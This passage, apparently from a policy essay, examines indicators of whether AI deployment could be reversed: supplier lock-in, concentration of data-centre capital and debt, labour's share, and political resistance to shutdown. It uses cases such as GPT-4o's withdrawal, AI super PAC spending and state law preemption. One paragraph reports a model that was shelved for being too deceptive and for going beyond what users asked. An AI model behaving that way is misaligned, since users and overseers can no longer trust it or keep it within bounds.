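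The paperwork stays the same throughout. Customers buy only systems that meet a required minimum of openness, such as a set of documents and test results. The seller provides only this minimum, because more openness would cost money and make penalties more likely.

The table uses the paper's example, in which θ is 0.6 and the required openness is 0.2. The rows for switching costs of 1 and 9 come from the paper, and the other two follow from the same equations.

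| Cost of switching, s | Openness, t | Monitoring, m | Effort to prevent harm, e | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Unlimited | 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Lock-in doubles the chance of harm in this example, but an inspector who read only the seller's documents would see no difference between the four cases. Even when switching is free, the chance of harm is 0.21, because the regulator still gets too little evidence.

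The amount of monitoring is an ambiguous sign. The customer does no monitoring under unlimited lock-in, but when Burnat and Davidson add strong independent audits to the example, the customer also stops monitoring, because the seller prevents all harm and there is nothing left to find. Someone who noticed that insurers had stopped checking their AI suppliers would need separate figures on wrongly settled claims to know whether to worry.

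Burnat and Davidson chose their numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. Their model has one seller and one round of choices, so it leaves out the fear of losing future customers, which could keep a seller's efforts up. They suggest measuring lock-in by how much of a customer's software works with only one supplier, what retraining would cost, and how often customers switch. Researchers could then test the model by checking whether monitoring increases after new rules make switching easier.

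### When heavy use does little harm

Heavy use of a system, and even the loss of a skill, may not matter much if people have a good substitute. Sharma and colleagues count a loss of skill as disempowering only when people need the skill to understand the world or act on their own values. They give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS but can still do both as well as before.

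By that standard, a clerk who can no longer write a polite letter unaided has probably lost little of importance. Losing the ability to tell whether a claim is fair matters more, because the office then has nobody who can challenge the AI system's decisions. Usage figures might be the same for both tasks.

A second AI supplier is only a partial substitute for human clerks. An office with two suppliers and no clerks could do well on every measure of supplier concentration and replacement and still depend completely on AI.

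The two suppliers might also fail together. If each were unavailable 1 percent of the time and their failures were unrelated, the office would be without both for less than an hour a year. If half of each supplier's downtime came from a cloud company they shared, the office would be without both for about 44 hours a year.

Outsiders can seldom find out which of these situations a firm is in. AI companies hold the usage records and decide what to publish, employers rarely test staff without the tools, and contracts with suppliers are usually confidential. A firm could disclose a great deal by estimating, for each important task, how much of its normal output it could restore within a week using only its own staff, and how much using another supplier. If the firm had never tried either, these estimates would be guesses.

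## Concentration of capital as an indicator

Even if every firm could manage without its AI supplier, the money already spent on AI could make giving it up expensive for everyone else. One proposed indicator is therefore how much capital has been invested in AI and how few companies control that capital.

### How invested capital makes a change harder to undo

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build, lasts six years and costs $1 billion a year to run. Ignoring interest, a company will build it only if it expects revenue above about $2.7 billion a year. Once the company has spent the $10 billion, if it could sell the equipment for only $1 billion for another use, it will keep the centre open as long as revenue stays above about $1.2 billion a year. If revenue is between those two figures, the company will keep running a centre that nobody would build again.

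This is hysteresis, and it is strong here because the equipment has few other uses. If the equipment could be sold for $7 billion, the company would close the centre once revenue fell below about $2.2 billion.

Borrowing and share ownership then spread the possible loss to more people. A pension fund that tracks a stock index holds each company roughly in proportion to its market value, so its members invest in AI without deciding to. Suppose a saver has $60,000 of their $100,000 in such a fund, and AI companies make up 30 percent of the index. If those companies' shares lose half their value, the saver loses $9,000. So even people who never use AI can have a reason to vote against restricting it.

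Governments come to rely on the same companies for growth and tax revenue. A minister who restricts AI reduces that revenue within a year or two, while the benefit may come decades later. As Genus and Stirling point out, Collingridge's approach implies that states should avoid propping up a favoured technology with subsidies or tax allowances, which would tie their budgets to it.

The number of owners also matters. If thousands of companies each own a small data centre, few of them will lose enough from a new limit to spend much on opposing it. Four large owners each have a lot to lose and can agree on a response in one meeting.

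Stranded equipment and investors' losses raise C, the burden of going back. Pressure from owners and a government's need for revenue lower W, the burden that those in power would accept.

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes this as a loop in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes AI more capable, and capability raises hopes of productivity, which attract more finance. Herrera also identifies a weak point in the loop: finance can grow faster than the productivity investors are betting on. The paper offers a set of concepts and does not test them on data.

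### Collingridge's signs in AI data centres

Collingridge looked for four signs that a technology would be hard to correct: heavy capital needs, long lead times, large units and dependence on special infrastructure. According to Genus and Stirling, he applied them to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Such large technologies may produce cheaply once they are running, but when the original decision was wrong, correcting it is slow and expensive for society.

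AI data centres need a lot of capital, and a single one can be very large. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the biggest one operating, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers, about the output of a nuclear reactor.

Lead times fit less well. xAI said it built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days in 2024, inside an existing factory, whereas a nuclear power station usually takes more than five years to build. New power stations and grid connections for data centres can also take years, but a company that can build in months can wait for better evidence before committing.

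The infrastructure is only partly specialized for AI. AI chips suit a narrow range of calculations, though scientists could use some of them for research. The buildings, cooling systems and power lines could serve other computers.

Data centres also age quickly, a factor missing from Collingridge's list. Companies usually write off servers over about five or six years, so the owner of a data centre must decide whether to reinvest far sooner than the owner of a dam. In the example above, suppose the building and power connection account for $4 billion of the cost and outlast the chips. New chips then cost $6 billion, and buying them is worthwhile if revenue is above $2 billion a year. A company starting from nothing would need $2.7 billion. The owner therefore still has a reason to continue at the old site, but a much weaker one than when the chips were new. A measure of lock-in should count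 the value remaining in the equipment and contracts and exclude past spending on anything that has worn out.

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey estimate that world demand for data centres will grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030, with AI accounting for around 70 percent of capacity by then. If the estimate is right, about two thirds of the capacity needed in 2030 did not exist in 2023, when the boom began, and declining to build a data centre is much cheaper than closing one.

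### Debt and promises to pay

In November 2026 the US Federal Reserve published its first close look at how companies finance data centres. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by October companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt made up about 31 percent of new investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6 percent.

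Seven large technology companies had also made more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not count as debt. Over $1 trillion of this was for signed leases that had not yet started. The rest was mostly contracts that require the companies to pay whether or not they use what they ordered, and guarantees of equipment's future value.

The $3 trillion adds up future payments without discounting them, so it is not comparable with debt, as the Federal Reserve warns. A lease that costs $100 million a year for 15 years adds $1.5 billion to the total, but its present value at 6 percent interest is only about $970 million. The guarantees may cost nothing if the equipment keeps its value.

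These guarantees become expensive when the company behind them can least afford to pay, though. Suppose a chipmaker guarantees that a customer's chips will still be worth $500 million when the customer's loan falls due, but they are worth only $200 million. The chipmaker owes $300 million, probably in a year when it is also selling few new chips. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese news story about the same Federal Reserve report, adds that chip designers and large cloud companies often buy shares in the smaller firms they support. Money then circulates among companies that all depend on demand for AI, and a downturn could hurt them far more than their stated debts suggest.

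A law that sharply limited AI would affect these companies much as a fall in demand would, so the figures show roughly who would suffer from such a law. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the developers' debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure, but that figure includes electricity companies and private credit funds, much of whose business is unrelated to AI.

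The Federal Reserve's information is also incomplete. In August, Gomes (2026) wrote in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* that complexity and financial innovation were the central bank's new challenge. The November report filled part of the gap, but private loans still make the total hard to measure. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said that when investors become fearful, "it is hard to know where risk resides".

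The Federal Reserve surveyed 23 market participants in September and October, and 87 percent named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in May. They were mostly worried about share prices, cyberattacks and complicated financing. Their answers are evidence that a crash would spread, but they don't show whether society could do without AI.

### AI's share of economic growth

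The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate was 3.4 percent. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the revision to consumer spending and business investment driven by AI and software.

Estimates of how much U.S. growth AI accounts for vary widely. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) put the share at around a third. In November, EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reported an estimate by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that in the third quarter, imports of computers and chips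 reduced growth by about as much as investment in computers and software raised it, so AI's direct net contribution was close to zero by this measure.

The difference comes mainly from imports. If an American company spends $100 billion on data centres, $70 billion of it on imported chips, investment rises by $100 billion but US output rises by only $30 billion. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) quotes a paper in which Federal Reserve economists complain that national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists have to piece its contribution together from broader categories.

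The figure after imports is better for judging reversibility. If the company in this example cancelled its plans, American output would fall by $30 billion. Chip factories abroad would lose the other $70 billion, and their governments would have the stronger reason to object.

Even that figure may be too high, because some AI investment displaces other construction. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that investment in structures other than data centres had been falling since the start of 2025, and that businesses in several parts of the country could not find construction workers. If data-centre building stopped, some of those workers would return to other projects. But Baker also argues that gains in share prices are driving consumer spending. If so, a collapse in AI shares would reduce spending even in shops unconnected with AI.

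A more basic problem with using growth as a warning is that a contribution to growth measures how much investment has risen, so it can be near zero when reliance on that investment is greatest. Ignoring imports, if AI investment rises from 2 to 3 percent of output in one year, it adds about one percentage point to growth. If it then stays at 3 percent, it adds almost nothing, yet a complete halt would cut output by 3 percent. A government watching the growth figures could conclude that the economy no longer depended on AI investment.

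These figures also measure the building of AI rather than its use. In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Rubinton and Patro (2026) point out that the investment boom was already affecting output while economists still disagreed about AI's effect on productivity. An insurer that had replaced its clerks with AI would be just as dependent on it in a year when nobody built a data centre.

### What a concentration index misses

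The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which regulators use to judge company mergers. It is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares in percent. For four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent it is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000.

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. For example, a score of 3,000 is equivalent to about 3.3 equal-sized companies.

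Now suppose the two largest companies depend on the same lender and the same guarantees, so that if one fails the other will too. Treating them as one company with 70 percent of the market gives

70² + 20² + 10² = 5,400,

which is like having fewer than two equal companies. The market shares have not changed, and an official who knew only those shares would still calculate 3,000.

The higher figure applies when the question is how many companies would be left after a financial shock. The two companies might still compete fiercely for customers, so 3,000 could be the right figure for studying how prices are set. A link might also be partial. Counting it at half strength gives 4,200, but the analyst would have to justify that weight.

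Shared suppliers create the same kind of link between companies. The news agency Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the chipmaker Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion, with about 93 percent coming from data centres. If four cloud companies all buy from Nvidia, bad management at one does not affect the others, but all four are affected if Nvidia stops delivering.

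The result also depends on which quantity the shares measure. Companies might have equal shares of revenue from AI services while one of them owns most of the computing power, or the reverse. Shares of computing power matter most for questions about shutdown, while shares of profit may matter more for questions about political influence.

### Scoring companies too important to fail

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of central banks and bank supervisors, uses a broader measure to score the largest banks. It calculates each bank's share of the sample's total in five categories, then averages the five shares. A bank with 5 percent of the total for size, 3 for interconnection, 2 for services that would be hard to replace, 4 for complexity and 6 for cross-border business averages 4 percent, or 400 basis points (hundredths of a percent). A bank that scores 130 or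 more must fund itself with more capital from its owners, so that taxpayers are less likely to have to rescue it.

Nobody has an official score of this kind for AI companies. The table suggests what one would need.

| Category | Examples of what supervisors measure at a bank | What they would need to know about an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total lending and other exposures | Computing power it controls, and the work that runs on it |
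| Interconnection | Loans to and from other financial firms | Guarantees, leases and shareholdings that link it to other AI firms and lenders |
| Substitutability | Payments it processes for others | How long its customers would take to move elsewhere |
| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | Commitments outside its balance sheet, and separate companies set up to own data centres |
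| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | Essential customers in countries with no authority over it |

Accounts and contracts contain some of this information, but no one will know how long it takes customers to move elsewhere until some try. The Federal Reserve also publishes only combined totals for the seven technology companies, whereas a score requires each company's commitments and the names of its counterparties.

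A score built this way would also miss growth in the industry as a whole. Each bank's score is its share of a total, so if every bank doubled in size, no score would change. Similarly, an AI score could stay constant for ten years while a country's reliance on the whole industry grew tenfold. Supervisors want to know which bank would do the most damage by failing, but assessing reversibility requires knowing how much damage would follow if the whole AI industry had to shrink.

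Rescuing a company also differs from rescuing its service. If an AI company went bankrupt, its creditors could sell its data centres to a rival, and the same machines might be processing an insurer's claims a week later. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help finance AI chips, then said the company was not seeking one. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because other leading developers would take the place of any that failed.

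Sacks's reasoning is good for a company that fails alone, but weaker if the leading developers share lenders, chips and guarantees, because a shock that ruined one could leave the others unable to buy its assets. It is also easier for a government to promise not to rescue companies before any of them needs it. In 2008 the American government let the bank Lehman Brothers fail, and within a day it was rescuing the insurer AIG.

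### Booms that ended in a crash

Two historical cases are strong evidence against treating heavy investment as a sign of permanence. British investors put large sums into railways in the 1840s, and railway shares then lost more than half their value. American companies laid large amounts of optical fibre in the late 1990s, and several of the largest went bankrupt within a few years. Investors lost money in both cases despite the sums involved, and neither government covered their losses.

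The present boom is on a similar scale. *Position*, a 2026 paper in favour of taxing AI use, cites a White House comparison between AI investment and railway investment in industrial Britain. According to 樊's account of the Federal Reserve's report, the pace of data-centre investment may soon exceed that of the telecoms boom. Strong cash flows let the large cloud companies pay for much of this investment without borrowing, at least until 2026.

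Economists still disagree about whether the investment will pay off. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond contrasts two views. Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that very large economic gains were unlikely given the tasks AI models were meant to perform, while Erik Brynjolfsson expects massive productivity gains. AI has become far more capable since Acemoglu wrote, but even a very useful technology can earn investors less than they paid for it.

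Both earlier crashes destroyed fortunes but left the technology in place. In Britain, trains kept running on the new lines, and internet companies later used the spare fibre at low prices. A crash therefore reverses the financing of a technology but not its use. It may even speed up adoption, because new owners who bought the equipment at a discount can charge less for it.

Much of what an AI crash left behind would be less durable than railway track and optical fibre, which last for decades, because AI chips might be outdated before demand recovered. The buildings, power connections and trained models would last, and the models cost far less to run than to develop. An insurance office could therefore pay less for its claims system after a crash than before it, and hire no clerks.

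According to Herrera, AI becomes infrastructure when other people organise their work around it and cannot replace it without serious disruption, so technical size alone is not enough. A small data centre that runs a hospital's records may be almost impossible to close, while a huge one that runs experiments may matter little to anyone outside the company.

### When concentration makes shutdown easier

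If five sites ran 80 percent of a country's AI systems, officials could halt most of them with five orders. If the same computing power were spread across 50,000 offices, officials would first have to find it. A rising concentration index can mean that a shutdown has become physically easier but politically harder.

Which effect is stronger depends partly on where the sites are. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A government with the biggest sites on its own territory can at least send inspectors. A country whose companies use servers abroad can forbid those companies to connect, but it cannot order the servers to stop or ensure that they keep running.

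Reversal also requires more than access to the machines. The insurance office could switch off its AI system in a minute, but it still could not settle claims by hand.

### Labour's share and the comparison with oil states

Concentration of capital can also mean that capital's owners receive more of a country's income and workers receive less. The *International Business Times* reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

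This figure is striking but ambiguous. It leaves out the earnings of the self-employed. Economists have also linked earlier falls in labour's share to foreign competition, weaker trade unions and the growing market power of large companies. AI could lower labour's share without replacing any workers. Suppose national income is 100 and pay is 50. If chipmakers' profits add 1 to national income and nobody's pay changes, labour's share falls to 50/101, or 49.5 percent.

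*Position* explains why a much larger fall would matter to governments. It takes from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood a formula for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of output:

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If we set ε to 0.5 for illustration, the limit is about 40 percent of output when labour's share is 49.6 percent. If labour's share fell to 25 percent, the limit would be 22 percent, and at 10 percent it would be under 10. A government facing such a low limit would have to find another source of tax revenue, most obviously the owners of AI.

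*Position*, like Kulveit and colleagues, compares such a government with an oil state, which depends little on taxing its citizens. It argues that a state living on taxes from AI companies would lose its incentive to look after its people, and that governments should therefore tax AI use before this happens.

The paper overstates its case when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The World Bank classes Saudi Arabia and Oman as high-income countries.

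Political scientists also dispute whether oil causes bad government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that they found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the income, and a large oil industry does not by itself free a government from depending on its citizens. Norway, the usual counterexample, had working elections and courts before it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and kept them afterward.

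AI income also differs from oil income. An oil field can't move abroad, but *Position* itself warns that AI companies can shift profits to low-tax countries. A government that lost its labour taxes and failed to collect from AI companies would be short of money. That is a different problem from no longer needing its citizens, and it might make the government need its remaining taxpayers more than ever.

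The comparison suggests a more direct indicator than labour's share, which is how much of a government's revenue comes from broad taxes on its people and how much from a few companies. By that measure, the United States was far from being an oil state in 2024. According to the Congressional Budget Office, about 84 percent of federal revenue that year came from personal income and payroll taxes, and about 11 percent from taxes on company profits. But personal income tax includes tax on investment gains, so some of that 84 percent already depended on the price of AI shares.

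## Political resistance to shutdown as an indicator

A government that depends on AI companies for revenue has a reason not to restrict them, but it might still do so if the danger seemed great enough. Political resistance to shutdown is a more direct sign of whether it would. If officials could easily switch a system off but none ever would, its deployment is effectively irreversible.

TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, came close to this position. In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law banning the app from January 2025 unless its owner sold the American business. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and the app went offline for about half a day. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement for a year, until the sale went through in January 2026. The ban was lawful and technically easy, but about 170 million Americans used the app, and the president did not want to take it from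 them.

### How resistance builds

If the insurance office went back to human clerks, customers would probably object first, because they now get a decision within the hour. Each would lose only some convenience, so they might complain but would seldom organise. After a few years of use, the technicians who maintain the AI system and the supplier's shareholders, including pension funds, depend on it for income. They have more to lose than the customers, and so more reason to pay a lobbyist.

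Officials can also come to rely on the system. Suppose the insurance regulator starts using the same supplier's AI to look for fraud and lays off its investigators. An official who proposed switching the AI off would then be proposing to disable their own department.

Laws can protect an automated system without mentioning it. If every insurer uses such a system to settle small claims within a day, parliament might make that deadline a legal requirement. An insurer that returned to slower human clerks would then be breaking the law. In the first year, its manager could have gone back by apologising to some customers, but now it would take an act of parliament, which the system's supplier, the supplier's investors and the regulator would all oppose.

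The order can differ. An army might depend on an AI system that the public never uses, so the resistance would start with officials.

### What observers can count

Much of this activity leaves public records, but each kind of record has more than one explanation.

| What to count | Possible sign of growing resistance | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign and lobbying money | AI companies spend more to prevent restrictions | Rival AI companies are spending against each other |
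| Bills to restrict or protect AI | Restrictions fail and protections pass | The failed bills were badly written |
| Deadlines and exemptions | Governments keep postponing a rule or excusing firms from it | Regulators were not ready to enforce it |
| Polls that name the price of a pause | People would pay less for a pause than before | People have become less worried about AI |

It can be hard to tell whether a government postponed an AI rule because of political resistance or for practical reasons. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, then in August 2025 moved its start from February to June 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the European Union's main rules for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months. The technical standards companies needed were late, as the Commission said, but companies had also lobbied for a delay. A single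 postponement is therefore weak evidence of resistance, though a second one after the standards were ready would be much stronger evidence.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for over a year, and some users had grown fond of its warm manner. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested online under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

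OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. In a notice dated 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought GPT-4o back because some paying users needed more time to move their work to a new model. By the time of the notice, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o, and OpenAI considered its newer models good enough to replace it. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained of too little notice, but OpenAI went ahead.

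The 0.1 percent figure probably understates how many people cared, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o. That is still a small group, but one of similar size may have been enough to reverse the first withdrawal, since keeping an old model running for a while cost OpenAI little.

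Practical dependence only partly explained the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts. About 13 percent mentioned a practical need, such as work built around the model, while about 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to it. Around 6 percent did both. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 57,000 posts and found that 11 percent concerned collective action, such as petitions, and another 10 percent concerned users' rights and AI governance. Both studies cover only people who joined the discussion, so they cannot show how the much larger number of silent users felt.

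In this case resistance delayed a withdrawal by about six months and then failed. The second time, users had more warning, better substitutes and half a year to switch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described some users building their own replacements before the model disappeared.

But OpenAI was only replacing one AI model with another. A customer who used GPT-4o to draft business plans on 12 February could use a newer model on the 14th. If a protest can reverse even this kind of withdrawal within a day, a proposal to remove AI from people's work altogether would presumably meet far more resistance, though we can't estimate how much from the GPT-4o case.

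### AI money in the 2026 elections

In the United States, groups called super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) calculated from official filings that AI-funded super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats by 3 November.

That total combines two opposing campaigns. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

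The two networks' biggest fight was in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a candidate who had co-written a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The $23 million total greatly overstates the industry's resistance to regulation, because nearly two thirds of it supported Bores. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of regulation.

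After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

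Some reports make the defeat look larger than it was by combining AI money with cryptocurrency money. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that, in the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, the two industries' super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto groups had spent $64 million of the losing money on a single Senate race in Ohio.

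Voters may not have had AI in mind either. Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) examined more than 300 online advertising campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while another promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The winners' votes on AI bills would be better evidence of whether the money increased resistance. Spending in safe seats may matter more here than spending in close ones. White argues that the super PACs spend in safe seats to reward loyalty, and the members they support there are likely to stay in Congress for years.

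The two networks disagreed about rules for an industry that both expected to grow, not about whether to shut AI down. Their spending is therefore at most an early sign of how hard the industry would fight a shutdown.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

Attempts to remove the power to restrict AI bear more directly on reversibility. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

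The next major attempt was a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

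The opposition has continued. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC, an American privacy group, had contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections, although the new Congress might also pass a federal standard.

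An override matters because it reduces the number of governments that could order a return. Suppose each of the 50 states has a 2 percent chance in a given year of banning a harmful AI system. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If Congress alone could act, with the same 2 percent chance, the figure would be 0.02. The real difference is smaller, because states influence each other and a state can ban a system only within its own borders. But one state's ban would at least let people elsewhere see its effects.

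A federal law could also make a return easier. States can't easily control a company whose computers are spread across several of them, but a federal agency with the power to halt a dangerous model could do so with one order. Anyone who counts federal overrides of state law as signs of resistance should therefore check what new federal powers came with them. The 2025 proposal included almost none, while the June 2026 draft included audits.

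### Limits that voters and companies accept

On midterm election day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that the data centres lost all but one. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) names electricity costs and local control among the voters' concerns.

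Data centres were also an issue in state politics. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) notes that the winning candidate for governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. The new senator, James Talarico, wanted to end a state tax exemption for them that was projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion.

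These votes are strong evidence that companies could not simply buy public consent to build, but weaker evidence that voters would accept a shutdown. A town that refuses a data centre avoids the noise and the higher electricity bills, and its residents can still use AI that runs on computers in another state. If existing data centres had to close, the same residents might lose a service they use every day.

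Smith reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the election and suggests that investors were reacting to the new Congress. Other news may have contributed, but members who take office in January will know that restricting AI could cost many of their voters part of their savings.

Opinion polls also show wide support for limits on AI. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that meant developing AI more slowly. That October, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a poll in which 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. Only Gallup's question included a drawback, and few people would expect slower development to hurt them personally.

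A better poll would ask randomly assigned groups about the same pause at different prices. Suppose 70 percent support a one-year pause that costs their household nothing, 55 percent support it at $20 a month and 35 percent at $100. If support falls in a straight line between the last two prices, it reaches 50 percent at $40. If the poll were repeated two years later and this price had dropped to $15, the public's W, the burden it would accept to go back, would have fallen by more than half. A poll without prices might miss the change, because support for a free pause could still be 70 percent.

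AI companies have sometimes held back their own products. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what users had asked of it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

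OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading company would give up a launch for safety, but this was easier than withdrawing a product already in use because no customer had built any work around the model. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. By contrast, people had used GPT-4o for more than a year when OpenAI withdrew it, and the company restored it within a day. These two cases fit Collingridge's view that a technology is easiest to change early on, but they are too few to confirm it, especially as safety was the stated reason in only one.

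Governments have also been willing to intervene, as when US officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

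These employees do not make the final decision, and several fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. Their companies are also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only, though an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use would limit the number of outside users who might later resist a withdrawal, but the companies themselves could come to depend on the models without the public knowing.

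### When nobody proposes a shutdown

People openly resist a shutdown only when someone proposes one. If ten years pass without a fight over shutting down an AI system, it may be because everyone knows they could switch it off, or because nobody dares to try.

The frequency of blocked shutdowns depends on both how often someone proposes a shutdown and how often opponents block it. If someone proposes a shutdown in 5 percent of years and opponents block 90 percent of proposals, an observer sees a blocked shutdown in 4.5 percent of years. The observer sees the same frequency if someone proposes a shutdown in 90 percent of years and opponents block only 5 percent of proposals. To distinguish these cases, the observer has to count proposals as well as defeats, but in the first case there would be only one proposal every twenty years on average.

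Strong resistance can also make proposals rarer. The political scientist Matthew Crenson described such a case in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana had dirty air. East Chicago passed a law against it in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did not until 1962. Crenson found that U.S. Steel had done little openly to prevent a law, but its reputation for power was enough to keep people from pressing the issue. Campaign money may have a similar effect. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) attributes much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of their dominance.

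Open conflict may be most common partway through the process, because few people have a reason to defend the system at the start and few see any point in challenging it by the end. In 2026, AI seemed not to have reached that last stage in the United States, since politicians still proposed limits and sometimes won elections after doing so. But a later fall in the number of proposals would be ambiguous, because it could mean that people were satisfied or had given up.

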